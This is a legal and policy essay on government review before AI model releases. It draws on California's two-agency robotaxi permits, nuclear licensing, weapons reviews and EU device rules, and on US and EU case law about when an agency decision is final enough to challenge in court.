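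If applied to AI, these cases would affect the proposals very differently. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be the most open to challenge, because it sets no time limit and the Energy Department could treat unfinished tests as a bar to release. The American AI Security Act allows release once its 60-day limit passes, which answers the worry about endless delay, but 60 days is longer than the Chicago procedure. Warner's July bill looks less like a licence because it gives no official the power to refuse, although it still imposes a 21-day wait. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are less of a problem as long as developers can really decline the review.

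The argument that releasing a model is speech starts with cases about software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on it, partly because the rules lacked firm time limits and court review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers who publish weights can make a similar claim. Developers also choose how a model answers, and users have an interest in receiving what it writes.

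On the other side, people run a model's billions of weights, and hardly anyone reads them to learn an idea. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A rule about a model that can break into a hospital's computers is even easier to describe as a rule about function. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

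The argument that such a rule concerns only function seems strongest for cyberattacks that a model carries out itself. It is weaker for a biology test of whether the model explains how to make a pathogen, because officials would be judging what the text communicates. Government lawyers could cite national security to justify a longer review. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an appeals court let the CIA review a former officer's writings before publication, but it limited the review to 30 days, and the officer had signed a secrecy agreement.

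A drafter does not have to wait for the Supreme Court to decide whether releasing a model is speech. A review with a fixed limit of about 30 days, clear criteria and quick access to a judge would be useful to developers either way, and much easier to defend if release turned out to be speech. An agency that needed more time could ask the judge for it and explain why, and the developer could object. The judge would have to rule within days, since a month-long dispute about a two-week extension would delay the release longer than the extension itself.

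## One body or several: joining or separating assessment and approval

Each extra reviewer can delay a release, so adding one needs a good reason. One reason is that the people who test a system may be the wrong people to decide whether the public should have it. Another is that a release can raise two questions that require different knowledge.

The simplest arrangement is one body that both assesses and decides. The FDA's scientists analyse a company's trial data, and its officials approve or refuse the drug. An official who doesn't understand a result can ask the person who analysed it. The company deals with one agency and has one decision to challenge, and the public knows whom to hold responsible. But nobody outside the body has to check its work, and a body with a second task may let that task influence its safety decisions. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power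 as well as regulate it. Congress voted in 1974 to abolish it, largely because of that conflict, and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Alternatively, one body can assess and another decide, as when the European Medicines Agency evaluates a medicine and the European Commission authorises it, or when CAISI tests a model and other Commerce Department officials decide whether to restrict its export. Testers can then report a bad result without being held responsible for the delay it causes, and the decision-maker can consider things the testers know little about, such as how urgently hospitals need the product. But important information may not reach the decision-maker. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing's own employees. Boeing made a piece of flight-control software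 more powerful during development, officials certified the aircraft without fully understanding the change, and two crashes later killed 346 people.

Two bodies can also each issue a permit covering a different question. If the pharmacists' model also read patients' records, a medicines agency could judge its advice on doses while a privacy regulator judged its use of the records. Either could refuse on grounds within its own field, but a problem that belonged to neither field might go unexamined. Finally, a combined licence can replace several permits with one application and one decision. This saves time, but the body has to decide more questions at the start, often before anyone has built the product.

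### California's two permits for a driverless taxi

California uses two permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousine companies, decides whether the company may charge passengers for riding in them. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a staff approval from August, sets out most of the current procedure:

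1. The manufacturer applies to the DMV for a deployment permit and specifies the "operational design domain", meaning the places and conditions in which the cars can drive.
2. The DMV issues the permit if the file is complete and it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death.
3. The company operates at least one representative car on California roads for 30 days after receiving that permit.
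4. The company applies to the CPUC with the DMV permit, proof of insurance and a Passenger Safety Plan.
5. Anyone may protest within 20 days. Staff then draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it.

The Passenger Safety Plan covers matters such as how a blind passenger finds the right car, how passengers can reach a human during the ride and what the company does if someone threatens a passenger. The CPUC does not repeat the DMV's analysis of how well the car drives. The CPUC chose this division of work in November 2020 in a general ruling, the Deployment Decision, when hardly any driverless taxis were on the streets.

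If the company later wants to serve a new area, it needs an amended DMV permit. It must also send the CPUC an updated plan if the change materially affects how it protects passengers. CPUC staff can approve that update without a vote.

### The votes of 10 August 2023

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, applied to the CPUC in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides, which it could already offer free throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise, a General Motors company, could charge for late-evening rides in parts of the city and wanted to charge throughout the city at any hour. On 10 August 2023 the commissioners approved both applications by three votes to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

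San Francisco's transport agencies and its Office of Disability had protested and had documented driverless cars blocking traffic. Most of these cars were not Waymo's, but the city lacked the data to tell whether that was because Waymo's cars drove better or because they drove less. The city wanted the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, to let the fleet grow only in steps, and to give the public 30 days to examine performance data before each expansion.

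CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) approved Waymo's application despite the city's protest. Staff found the protest invalid, because a protest may not reopen an earlier commission order or rest purely on policy, and treated it as an ordinary comment. The commission still discussed the city's points and agreed that unplanned stops endanger both passengers and other people, writing that "public safety is passenger safety and vice versa". But the DMV had approved Waymo to operate throughout the city at all hours, so the commission would not narrow that area or limit the fleet. The Deployment Decision also contained no performance standard that Waymo had to meet. The commission left new data requirements to a separate rulemaking.

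The city had calculated that Waymo's cars were involved in injury crashes more often than the average human driver. Its figure appears to have come from two crashes in about 1.9 million miles. In one, another car hit a stationary Waymo from behind. In the other, by Waymo's account, nothing touched its car. The commission was right to reject the comparison, because two crashes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 3.8 per million miles. But such a small sample could not show that the cars were safer than human drivers either. Commissioner John Reynolds, in a CPUC press release on the votes, accepted that "we do not yet have the data" to compare them. The city's request for data before each expansion was a sensible response to that uncertainty, and the commission would have had to change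 its own rules to grant it.

In a motion on 16 August 2023, San Francisco asked the CPUC to suspend Waymo's authorisation until the commission had decided whether to rehear the case. The city counted more than 50 occasions on which driverless cars had driven over fire hoses, interfered at emergency scenes or otherwise obstructed first responders. The next day a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. So within about a week of the CPUC's votes, the DMV obtained the kind of limit that the CPUC had declined to set.

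In November the commission amended its reasoning but refused a rehearing, and San Francisco petitioned the California Court of Appeal. The court ruled for the commission on 14 January 2025 and rejected the city's crash figure for much the same reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025). It would have overturned the commission's findings only if no reasonable person could have reached them. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* says the court found it reasonable to rely on the DMV, whose knowledge of the subject "far eclipse[d]" the commission's.

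The city's main problem was that nobody had challenged the Deployment Decision itself. The commission had chosen in 2020 to focus on passengers, and the court saw no need for the commission to reconsider that choice when approving one company. A city that objects to how two agencies divide their work therefore has to challenge the division when they make it, which may be years before any cars block its streets.

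### What happened when Cruise lost its first permit

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. It braked hard but ran over her before stopping. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

A Cruise manager telephoned the CPUC the next day. Kong (2023), the analyst who took the call, gives a sworn account of it in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*. The manager told her that the car had stopped immediately and did not mention the dragging. At a meeting on 11 October, Kong learned that DMV staff were trying to get a longer video than the one Cruise had shared with them. The CPUC's enforcement staff had asked Cruise for video on 5 October and received the full recording on 19 October.

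The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its grounds, listed in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), included that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under the Deployment Decision, losing the DMV permit automatically suspended Cruise's CPUC authorisation, without a hearing or a vote. The suspension came 75 days after Cruise gained wider authority to charge passengers. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, welcomed the suspension and again called on the CPUC to reverse the unlimited expansion.

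The automatic rule mattered mostly for a restart, because cars that may not drive cannot carry passengers anyway. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which ordered Cruise to explain itself, warned that the commission could still suspend or revoke Cruise's permit even if the DMV lifted its suspension. The ruling also shows that companies had to send the CPUC every report that DMV rules required, at the same time as they sent it to the DMV. Once the DMV had found Cruise's reporting incomplete, the CPUC therefore treated that failure as a breach of its own order as well.

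In June 2024 Cruise settled with the CPUC for $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). NBC Bay Area reported that the passenger permit stayed suspended with no date for its return. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, so the agencies never had to work out how the service would restart.

Having two agencies helped somewhat here, because the DMV told Kong about the missing footage eight days before her colleagues received it from Cruise. But both agencies had started from Cruise's account, and requiring a company to send both the same report doesn't help if the report leaves out the worst part. Giving both agencies direct access to the car's recordings after any serious crash would have been more useful.

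### Expansions that staff approved

The commissioners voted on Waymo's first application, and their staff approved each later expansion.

| Area | DMV approval | Application to CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the application | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 (commissioners) | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 (staff) | 42 |
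| More of the Bay Area, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 (staff) | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California; new Ojai vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 (staff) | 198 |

Waymo's 2024 expansion drew five protests, all of which staff held invalid. Four of the protesters, including San Mateo County and Los Angeles's transport department, asked the commissioners to review the approval. CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024), which the commissioners adopted that June, found no legal error. It described the staff's task as "ministerial", which means applying fixed requirements without making policy. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance had replied that deciding whether a plan adequately protects the public requires judgement. The alliance had a point, since staff had assessed whether Waymo's updated plan was reasonable as well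 as complete.

Staff also approved the largest expansion, which covered 18 counties and let Waymo more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say in whether they got the service. Staff ruled that local control was a policy question for a rulemaking and that road safety was a matter for the DMV.

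On 1 May, however, the same staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars. Waymo described its incident teams, changes to operations and messages to riders. The staff could therefore ask how disruptions affect passengers, although they had refused to consider San Diego's complaint about the trolley. The process took 266 days from the DMV's approval, including 68 before Waymo applied to the CPUC. The second permit can evidently take a long time even when staff make the decision and the first agency has already given its approval.

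### The question that fell between the agencies

A driverless taxi can stop in front of a fire station without hitting anyone or endangering its passenger. The DMV's permit test concentrated on accidents and injuries, while the CPUC's plan concentrated on passengers. The DMV did require companies to write plans for dealing with police and firefighters, but this did not prevent the incidents that San Francisco documented. When the taxi workers complained in 2024 that Waymo's safety plan included too little about first responders, the CPUC replied that its rules did not require the plan to cover them and that the DMV might be the better agency to handle the problem.

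The public could not easily get an answer from either agency. Anyone could file a formal protest with the CPUC, which left road safety to the DMV. The DMV's permit rules had no comparable procedure for protesting a single application. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority argued in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) that both agencies' rules lacked sufficient transparency and performance standards.

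The DMV has since filled part of the gap with regulations adopted in April 2026, which also allow heavy driverless trucks on the roads, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must now explain to first responders how to move a vehicle off the road, and must support their training. Since 1 July, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. Under AB 1777, a 2024 state law, emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct the cars away. These rules are useful, but most came almost three years after the 2023 votes.

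The CPUC voted 5–0 on 3 December 2026 to change its own rules. If it suspended a permit only because the DMV had acted, reinstatement by the DMV can now be enough to restore the CPUC permit, unless a passenger-safety issue remains for the CPUC to resolve. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reports that the three companies had wanted DMV reinstatement to be enough in every such case. The decision also requires more companies to disclose where and when their cars can operate. It allows airport pickups under every CPUC programme for driverless cars if the airport consents, which gives airports a veto that cities still lack.

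### Nuclear reactors: two licences or one

The NRC both assesses and licenses reactors. Companies can apply for two licences in sequence or one combined licence. Under the two-step route, set out in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, a company can get a construction permit with a preliminary design. In granting the permit, the NRC does not normally approve the safety of any particular feature. When the plant is nearly finished, the company submits its final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence.

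The second decision therefore comes after the company has spent most of the money. The Shoreham plant on Long Island received its construction permit in 1973 and its full-power operating licence in 1989, after a long dispute over whether people nearby could escape in an emergency. By then its owner had agreed with New York State to close it. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially.

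The NRC introduced Part 52 in 1989 to avoid such cases. A company can obtain a combined licence to build and operate a plant before construction starts, but it has to submit a much more complete design. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must carry out, with a criterion for passing each one. The plant may not operate until the NRC finds that it has met all the criteria. Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia received its licence, which listed 398 items, in February 2012, and the NRC made its finding in August 2022. Someone who wants a hearing shortly before start-up has to show that the plant has missed or will miss a criterion, and how this would affect safety. Anyone with general objections to the plant must raise them in the earlier licensing proceeding.

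The combined licence works best when the design is settled, because later changes may need amendments. A developer with a new type of reactor may prefer two steps. Kairos Power chose this route for Hermes, its salt-cooled test reactor in Tennessee, and received a construction permit in December 2023. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to complete an overhaul of its rules by November 2026, so a new applicant should check which version applies. The combined licence and the finding before start-up are also in the Atomic Energy Act, which the NRC cannot change.

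An AI regulator could copy this by approving a developer's plan before training, with a list of tests and pass marks, and checking the results before release. But engineers know what a finished pump should do, whereas a frontier model may turn out to have abilities that none of the listed tests cover. The regulator would need the power to add a test when the results gave it good reason, though this would leave the developer with less certainty.

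### Autonomous weapons: two reviews by mostly the same people

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a system before formal development starts. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The directive exempts some systems, such as supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

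At the early review, the officials examine the design and the plans. They consider whether commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, how the developers intend to test the weapon and what a preliminary legal review has found. At the later review, they have test results from realistic conditions, as well as the training materials and operating procedures. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

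Two of the three reviewers take part both times, so they can check whether the developers did what they promised. An early refusal also saves the cost of building something the department will never use. For AI models, it could also prevent harm during testing, like the harm models did at Hugging Face. The weakness is that all the reviewers serve the department that wants the weapon, and outsiders seldom learn what they decided.

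### One European assessment under two laws

Software that uses AI to find tumours in scans can fall under both the EU's Medical Device Regulation and, from August 2028, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, one assessment covers both laws. The manufacturer follows the procedure for medical devices, and the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of it. The manufacturer can keep one technical file and signs one declaration that the product complies with both laws. In December 2025 the Commission proposed changing how the AI Act applies to medical devices, so manufacturers should check the rules again before 2028.

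The assessor is a "notified body", usually a private company that a national authority has designated for this work. To cover both laws, it must show that it has the necessary expertise in AI. If the device passes, the notified body issues a certificate and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device. No ministry has to approve the device separately. For most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider does the assessment itself.

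Combining the assessments makes sense because the questions overlap. An AI scan reader that misses tumours in older patients has a medical fault and a data fault, and two assessors might each demand a different repair. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body that assesses it, which gives that body a reason to be lenient. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was certifying its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that, under the law of the time, a notified body had no general duty to inspect the implants or make surprise visits, although it had to act on signs of trouble. European law now requires unannounced visits to device manufacturers. A combined assessment depends on one assessor, so it needs closer supervision than an assessment that somebody else will repeat.

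### Choosing an arrangement

A practical way to find out whether two questions are separable is to ask each body, without consulting the other, which of 20 past incidents it would handle. In California, a collision with a cyclist would clearly go to the DMV and an assault in a shared taxi to the CPUC. Their answers about the blocked fire engine would reveal the problem before anyone had issued a permit. Tests of a frontier model's hacking skill and its knowledge of pathogens need different specialists, but they aren't separable, because a change to how the model refuses requests can alter both results. Here it is better to have several assessors and one body that decides than two bodies that each issue a permit.

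A second permit is worth having only if the second body can judge something for itself, and so can name a realistic case in which it would refuse a release that the first body had approved. The CPUC can refuse a permit to a company with no means of helping a trapped passenger, but it could not refuse one for bad driving, because it relied on the DMV to assess that. If the second body would only check the first one's certificate, the law can make that certificate a condition of release and save the company a second application. A minister or board without technical knowledge may still be the right decision-maker if the choice involves competing public interests, but it should then have to explain how it weighed them.

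The law should also specify what happens to the second permit if the first body withdraws its own. Automatic suspension is the safest rule, because it takes effect at any hour and does not require the two agencies to agree. If a security agency suspended the pharmacists' model over a leak and later cleared it, the medicines agency might need to check whether the repair had changed the advice on doses before the model returned to use. Giving that agency a short period to object, perhaps ten working days, would allow this without requiring a new application. One of the two bodies should be responsible for telling users about the suspension.

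Finally, people must be able to challenge the decision that settles the matter. If an assessor's finding binds the body that issues the permit, a lawsuit against the permit is of little use unless the court can also examine the finding. If there are two permits, the law should specify which body decides each question and where people can challenge its decision. San Francisco spent 17 months contesting the CPUC's decision, but the road safety judgement it most wanted to change was the DMV's.

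## When a decision is final enough to challenge

San Francisco had a decision to challenge in court because the CPUC had voted on a resolution and published it. Much of what officials do before an AI release produces no such decision. They test a model, call the developer, circulate a draft or let a deadline pass, and any of these can affect a launch as much as a formal refusal. Whether a judge will review such a step depends largely on whether it counts as final.

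In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies work and how courts review them, sets the general rule. It allows a lawsuit over "final agency action for which there is no other adequate remedy in a court". A court can also review the steps that led to the final action, but normally only after the agency has taken it.

### Why courts wait

The reasons for waiting are clearest in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980). In July 1973, during a gasoline shortage, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a complaint accusing eight oil companies of unfair competition. The law required the FTC to have "reason to believe" the accusation before issuing the complaint. Standard Oil said the FTC had no such reason and had given in to political pressure. The FTC had questioned only three of the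 company's officers beforehand, and its lawyers later admitted that they had not yet collected most of their evidence. The company asked a court to order the FTC to withdraw the complaint.

The Court held that the FTC's complaint against Standard Oil was not final. The complaint only opened a proceeding in which the company could dispute every charge, and it did not require the company to change its daily business. Early court review would deny the agency the chance to correct its own mistakes and apply its expertise. It would also mean reviewing the case piecemeal and perhaps unnecessarily, since the agency might rule for the company. The Court accepted that defending the case would be a substantial burden but did not count that as a legal consequence. The FTC's refusal to drop the complaint at Standard Oil's request did not make the complaint final either.

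Justice Stevens agreed with the result but doubted that the company could get a useful review later. If it lost before the FTC, no court would overturn the decision just because the agency had found its evidence late, and if it won, it would have nothing left to challenge. He seems right about the practical effect, so a court may never examine some of the steps that delay a developer's model.

### The two conditions for finality

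The usual American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). It has two conditions:

- The agency has finished making up its mind, so the act is not tentative or a step along the way.
- The act determines rights or obligations, or has legal consequences.

In *Bennett*, the Fish and Wildlife Service gave the Bureau of Reclamation a written opinion on a project of dams and canals that the Bureau runs on the border between Oregon and California. The Service concluded that the project was likely to jeopardise two species of fish, and that keeping reservoirs above certain levels would avoid this. Ranchers and irrigation districts who wanted the water sued the Service. The Court held that the opinion was final, because the Bureau could lawfully harm the fish only if it kept to the opinion's conditions. The government had argued that the opinion was not final because the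 Bureau was free to disregard it.

One body's opinion can therefore be final even though another body makes the last decision. Suppose a statute protected the maker of the pharmacists' model from prosecution only if the maker followed the conditions in a government laboratory's report. The report would then have legal consequences, even if a ministry still had to sign the approval. A court would probably also treat the NSA's recommendations under the American AI Security Act as final because, although they are called recommendations, developers would generally have to carry them out before deployment.

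*Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned an Idaho couple who had put dirt and rock on a two-thirds-acre lot to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the lot contained protected wetlands, ordered the couple to restore it and refused them a hearing. The government argued that the order was only a step in the agency's deliberations, since the EPA would have to sue to enforce it. In the order, the EPA also invited the couple to discuss its terms informally.

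The Court unanimously held that the order was final. The Sacketts had a legal duty to restore the land, and by the government's account they risked penalties of up to $75,000 for each day they waited for the EPA to sue. The invitation to talk gave them no right to have the agency reconsider. The Court also rejected the idea that Congress designed the statute to allow "the strong-arming of regulated parties" into compliance without a chance for judicial review.

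Four years later, in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2016) went a little further. Three companies wanted to mine peat on 530 acres in Minnesota. The Corps issued an "approved jurisdictional determination" that the land contained federally protected waters, because its wetlands had a significant connection to a river about 120 miles away. The determination did not order the companies to do anything. They could still apply for a permit, although one study had found that applicants for that kind of permit spent an average of 788 days and $271,596 on the process.

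The determination was final because it had a legal consequence. It denied the companies the protection from government lawsuits that they would have had if the Corps had found no protected waters on the land. Such a finding would have bound the Corps and the EPA for five years. The Corps could revise its determination if new information appeared, but agencies can revise most decisions, so this did not make the determination provisional. The Corps also issues "preliminary" determinations that land may contain protected waters. The Court described these as merely advisory, unlike approved determinations.

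An official who wants to give advice without creating a final decision should therefore avoid promises that bind the government. Suppose CAISI told a developer that a model had passed and that no federal agency would act against it for a year. If CAISI later refused to give another developer the same assurance, that developer might be able to challenge the refusal under the reasoning in *Hawkes*.

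Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, criticizes the second condition because it seems to stop courts from reviewing guidance that is not legally binding until the agency has enforced something. Companies may follow such guidance for years because they fear the consequences of ignoring it. The objection applies strongly to frontier models, since so much of the American system in 2026 consists of voluntary agreements and requests.

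### Decisions that belong to the president

The APA covers agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not one. Massachusetts had lost a House seat after the 1990 census, partly because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees abroad. The Commerce Secretary's report to the president was not final because the president could still have ordered changes. The president's act of sending the figures to Congress was final in the ordinary sense, but it was not the act of an agency.

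The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) applied the same reasoning to the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The Defense Secretary and an independent commission had recommended closing it, and opponents said both had broken the procedure set by Congress. The recommendations were not final, because the president could accept or reject them. The opponents could not challenge the president's decision either, because the statute left it to the president's discretion. Courts might therefore never review a serious procedural mistake made early in the process.

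Under these cases, people can still claim in court that a president has violated the Constitution, and they can often sue the official who carries out an order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), steel companies won a suit against the Commerce Secretary, who had seized their mills on President Truman's instructions.

Who signs an order under an AI statute can therefore affect whether a developer can challenge it in court. If the Commerce Secretary may suspend a model, the developer can normally seek review of the suspension under the APA, unless the statute provides otherwise. If the Secretary only recommends a suspension and the president decides, the developer may lose that route, even if no one intended this result. A drafter who wants to involve the president without that risk can have the Secretary consult the White House and then sign the order. The main obstacle to challenging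 a covered-model designation under Executive Order 14409 is that the designation imposes no duty. *Franklin* matters less there because the director of the NSA, an agency official, makes the designation.

### When nobody decides

If a reviewer does not respond, the application may still be pending, or the law may treat the silence as a refusal or an approval. American courts do not assume that silence decides the application either way.

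The APA lets people sue over an agency's failure to act, but the Supreme Court read this narrowly in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups wanted the government to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Court held that a judge can order only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take, and that a general duty to preserve the land left too much to the agency's choice. A judge who finds such a failure usually can order the agency to make a decision but can't dictate the outcome.

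A developer could enforce a provision that says "the NSA shall complete its evaluation within 30 days", but not one that says "the NSA shall promote the timely evaluation of models". If the agency has a duty to decide but no deadline, courts ask whether the delay is unreasonable. Under *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), they consider, among other things, whether Congress indicated a timetable, whether health is at stake and what other work the agency would have to put aside. A frontier model might be out of date before a court finished weighing these factors.

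A different problem arises when a law lets something take effect unless the agency objects, as in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016). Under the Federal Power Act, a new electricity rate takes effect after 60 days unless the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) orders otherwise. In February 2014, the operator of New England's grid held an auction in which power suppliers committed to provide capacity three years later. Too few suppliers competed, and the region's bill for one year rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the state of Connecticut objected that someone had used market power to raise the price.

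FERC had only four commissioners at the time. Two wanted to examine the rates and two would have approved them. The 60 days ran out, the rates took effect, and FERC's secretary issued a notice saying so. The court held that there was nothing to review. FERC acts by majority vote, so a tie was not an act, and the notice only reported that the rates had taken effect by statute. FERC had not failed in a duty either, because a hearing on the rates was optional under the law. The objectors could still file a complaint against the rates now in force, but they would bear the burden of proof. The judges called the chair's legal reason for not examining the rates "questionable at best" but said they had no power to rule on it.

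The opinion also compares two ways of writing a default approval. Under a telecommunications law, a petition "shall be deemed granted" if the Federal Communications Commission doesn't deny it in time. In an earlier case where the commission had split evenly, the same court held that Congress had granted the petition, so there was no agency decision. Under the law on casinos run by Native American tribes, an agreement between a tribe and a state counts as approved after 45 days, "but only to the extent" that it is consistent with the statute. The court had read those words as requiring the Interior Secretary to reject an unlawful agreement, and a judge could review a failure to do so.

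Congress changed the Federal Power Act in 2018. The new text, quoted in a 2023 Third Circuit decision, treats the missing order as an order accepting the rate if the 60 days expire because FERC's members are divided two against two or too few are in office to vote. Each commissioner must put a written statement of views on the record. An objector who asks for a rehearing can go to court if a continuing deadlock prevents an answer on the merits within 30 days. This change allowed opponents to sue when four commissioners split evenly in 2021 over new rules for an electricity market serving about fifty million people.

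The challengers lost, but the court gave their case a full review. The law firm Bracewell (2023) explains that the court applied the same standards as it would to an ordinary FERC order and treated the commissioners' statements as part of the record. The court found that the two supporting commissioners had given adequate reasons backed by substantial evidence. In another case, the D.C. Circuit (2023) said that a tied vote on a new electricity exchange in the Southeast had produced an order "by operation of law".

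The amendment covers only a tie or a lack of members. If FERC had a working majority and let the 60 days pass, the old problem would probably remain.

### What this means for AI models cleared by default

Several of the American proposals would let a developer release its model if the government misses a deadline. Suppose the NSA's tests suggest that a model can disable hospital equipment, but the agency misses the deadline for its report and the developer launches the model. If a group of hospitals challenged the launch, it would probably get the same answer as Public Citizen, because the statute allowed the release and no official decided anything. The developer would also have no finding in its favour to show its customers or insurers.

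Congress could copy the 2018 amendment and treat the expiry of the deadline as a decision made on that day. It would have to adapt the part about written statements, because the NSA has one director, not a panel whose members could each explain a vote. The statute could instead require the director to sign a short statement within five working days, listing the tests completed, the tests unfinished and any serious findings. Without that statement, a court would have jurisdiction but almost no record to examine.

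One argument against this is that a default rule gives the developer certainty about its launch date, and letting opponents sue immediately removes some of that certainty. Calling a missed deadline an approval could also mislead customers into thinking that the government had found the model safe. The statute should therefore say that expiry of the deadline permits release but implies no finding about safety. It should also keep the agency's power to act later if the tests reveal a danger. That power is of little use once a model's weights are published, so a default clearance to publish them should be open to immediate challenge.

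### Preparatory acts in European Union law

The EU's courts can review acts of EU institutions that are meant to have legal effects on others. The main case on timing, *IBM v Commission* (1981), is very similar to *Standard Oil*. In December 1980, the European Commission sent IBM a statement of objections, the document that sets out its accusations in a competition case. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul it.

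The Court held that people can challenge only a measure whose binding legal effects affect their interests by distinctly changing their legal position. The measure's form does not matter. In a procedure with several stages, the measure open to challenge is normally the one at the end that sets out the institution's definitive position. A statement of objections only prepares for that final decision, and IBM could raise any defect in the statement when challenging the decision itself. The Commission never made a final decision, because IBM gave undertakings in 1984 and the Commission suspended the case.

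Some steps in an investigation are separate enough from the final decision that a company can challenge them immediately. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Commission had decided that documents from the chemical company AKZO were not confidential and had given them to a competitor that had complained about AKZO. The Court held that AKZO could challenge this decision without waiting for the investigation to end, because annulling the final decision could not have undone the disclosure. An AI developer could make the same argument if the Commission decided to share the developer's source code with someone the developer considered a competitor, though no court has applied *AKZO* to an AI model.

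EU procedures often begin with a national authority and end with an EU institution, so people also need to know which court to use. In *Oleificio Borelli v Commission* (1992), an Italian company applied for EU money to build an olive oil mill. The region of Liguria gave an unfavourable opinion, and the Commission could not grant the money without a favourable one. The Court of Justice had no power to review the region's opinion. It held that the Italian courts had to do so, even if Italian law would normally have treated the opinion as a preparatory act that nobody could challenge.

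*Berlusconi and Fininvest* (2018) involved the opposite arrangement. The Bank of Italy proposed that the European Central Bank (ECB) oppose the acquisition of a large stake in an Italian bank, and the ECB did so. The proposal did not bind the ECB, which made its own decision. The Court of Justice held that only the EU's courts could review that decision, including any defect in the Italian proposal that might have affected it. National courts could not review the proposal, because two court systems could then reach conflicting conclusions about the same decision.

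The challenge therefore goes to the courts that review whichever body actually decided the point. If a national AI authority's negative opinion bound the Commission, the developer would challenge the opinion in the national court. If the Commission could depart from the opinion, the developer would wait for the Commission's decision and challenge that in the EU courts in Luxembourg. This question should rarely arise for general-purpose models, because the AI Office is part of the Commission.

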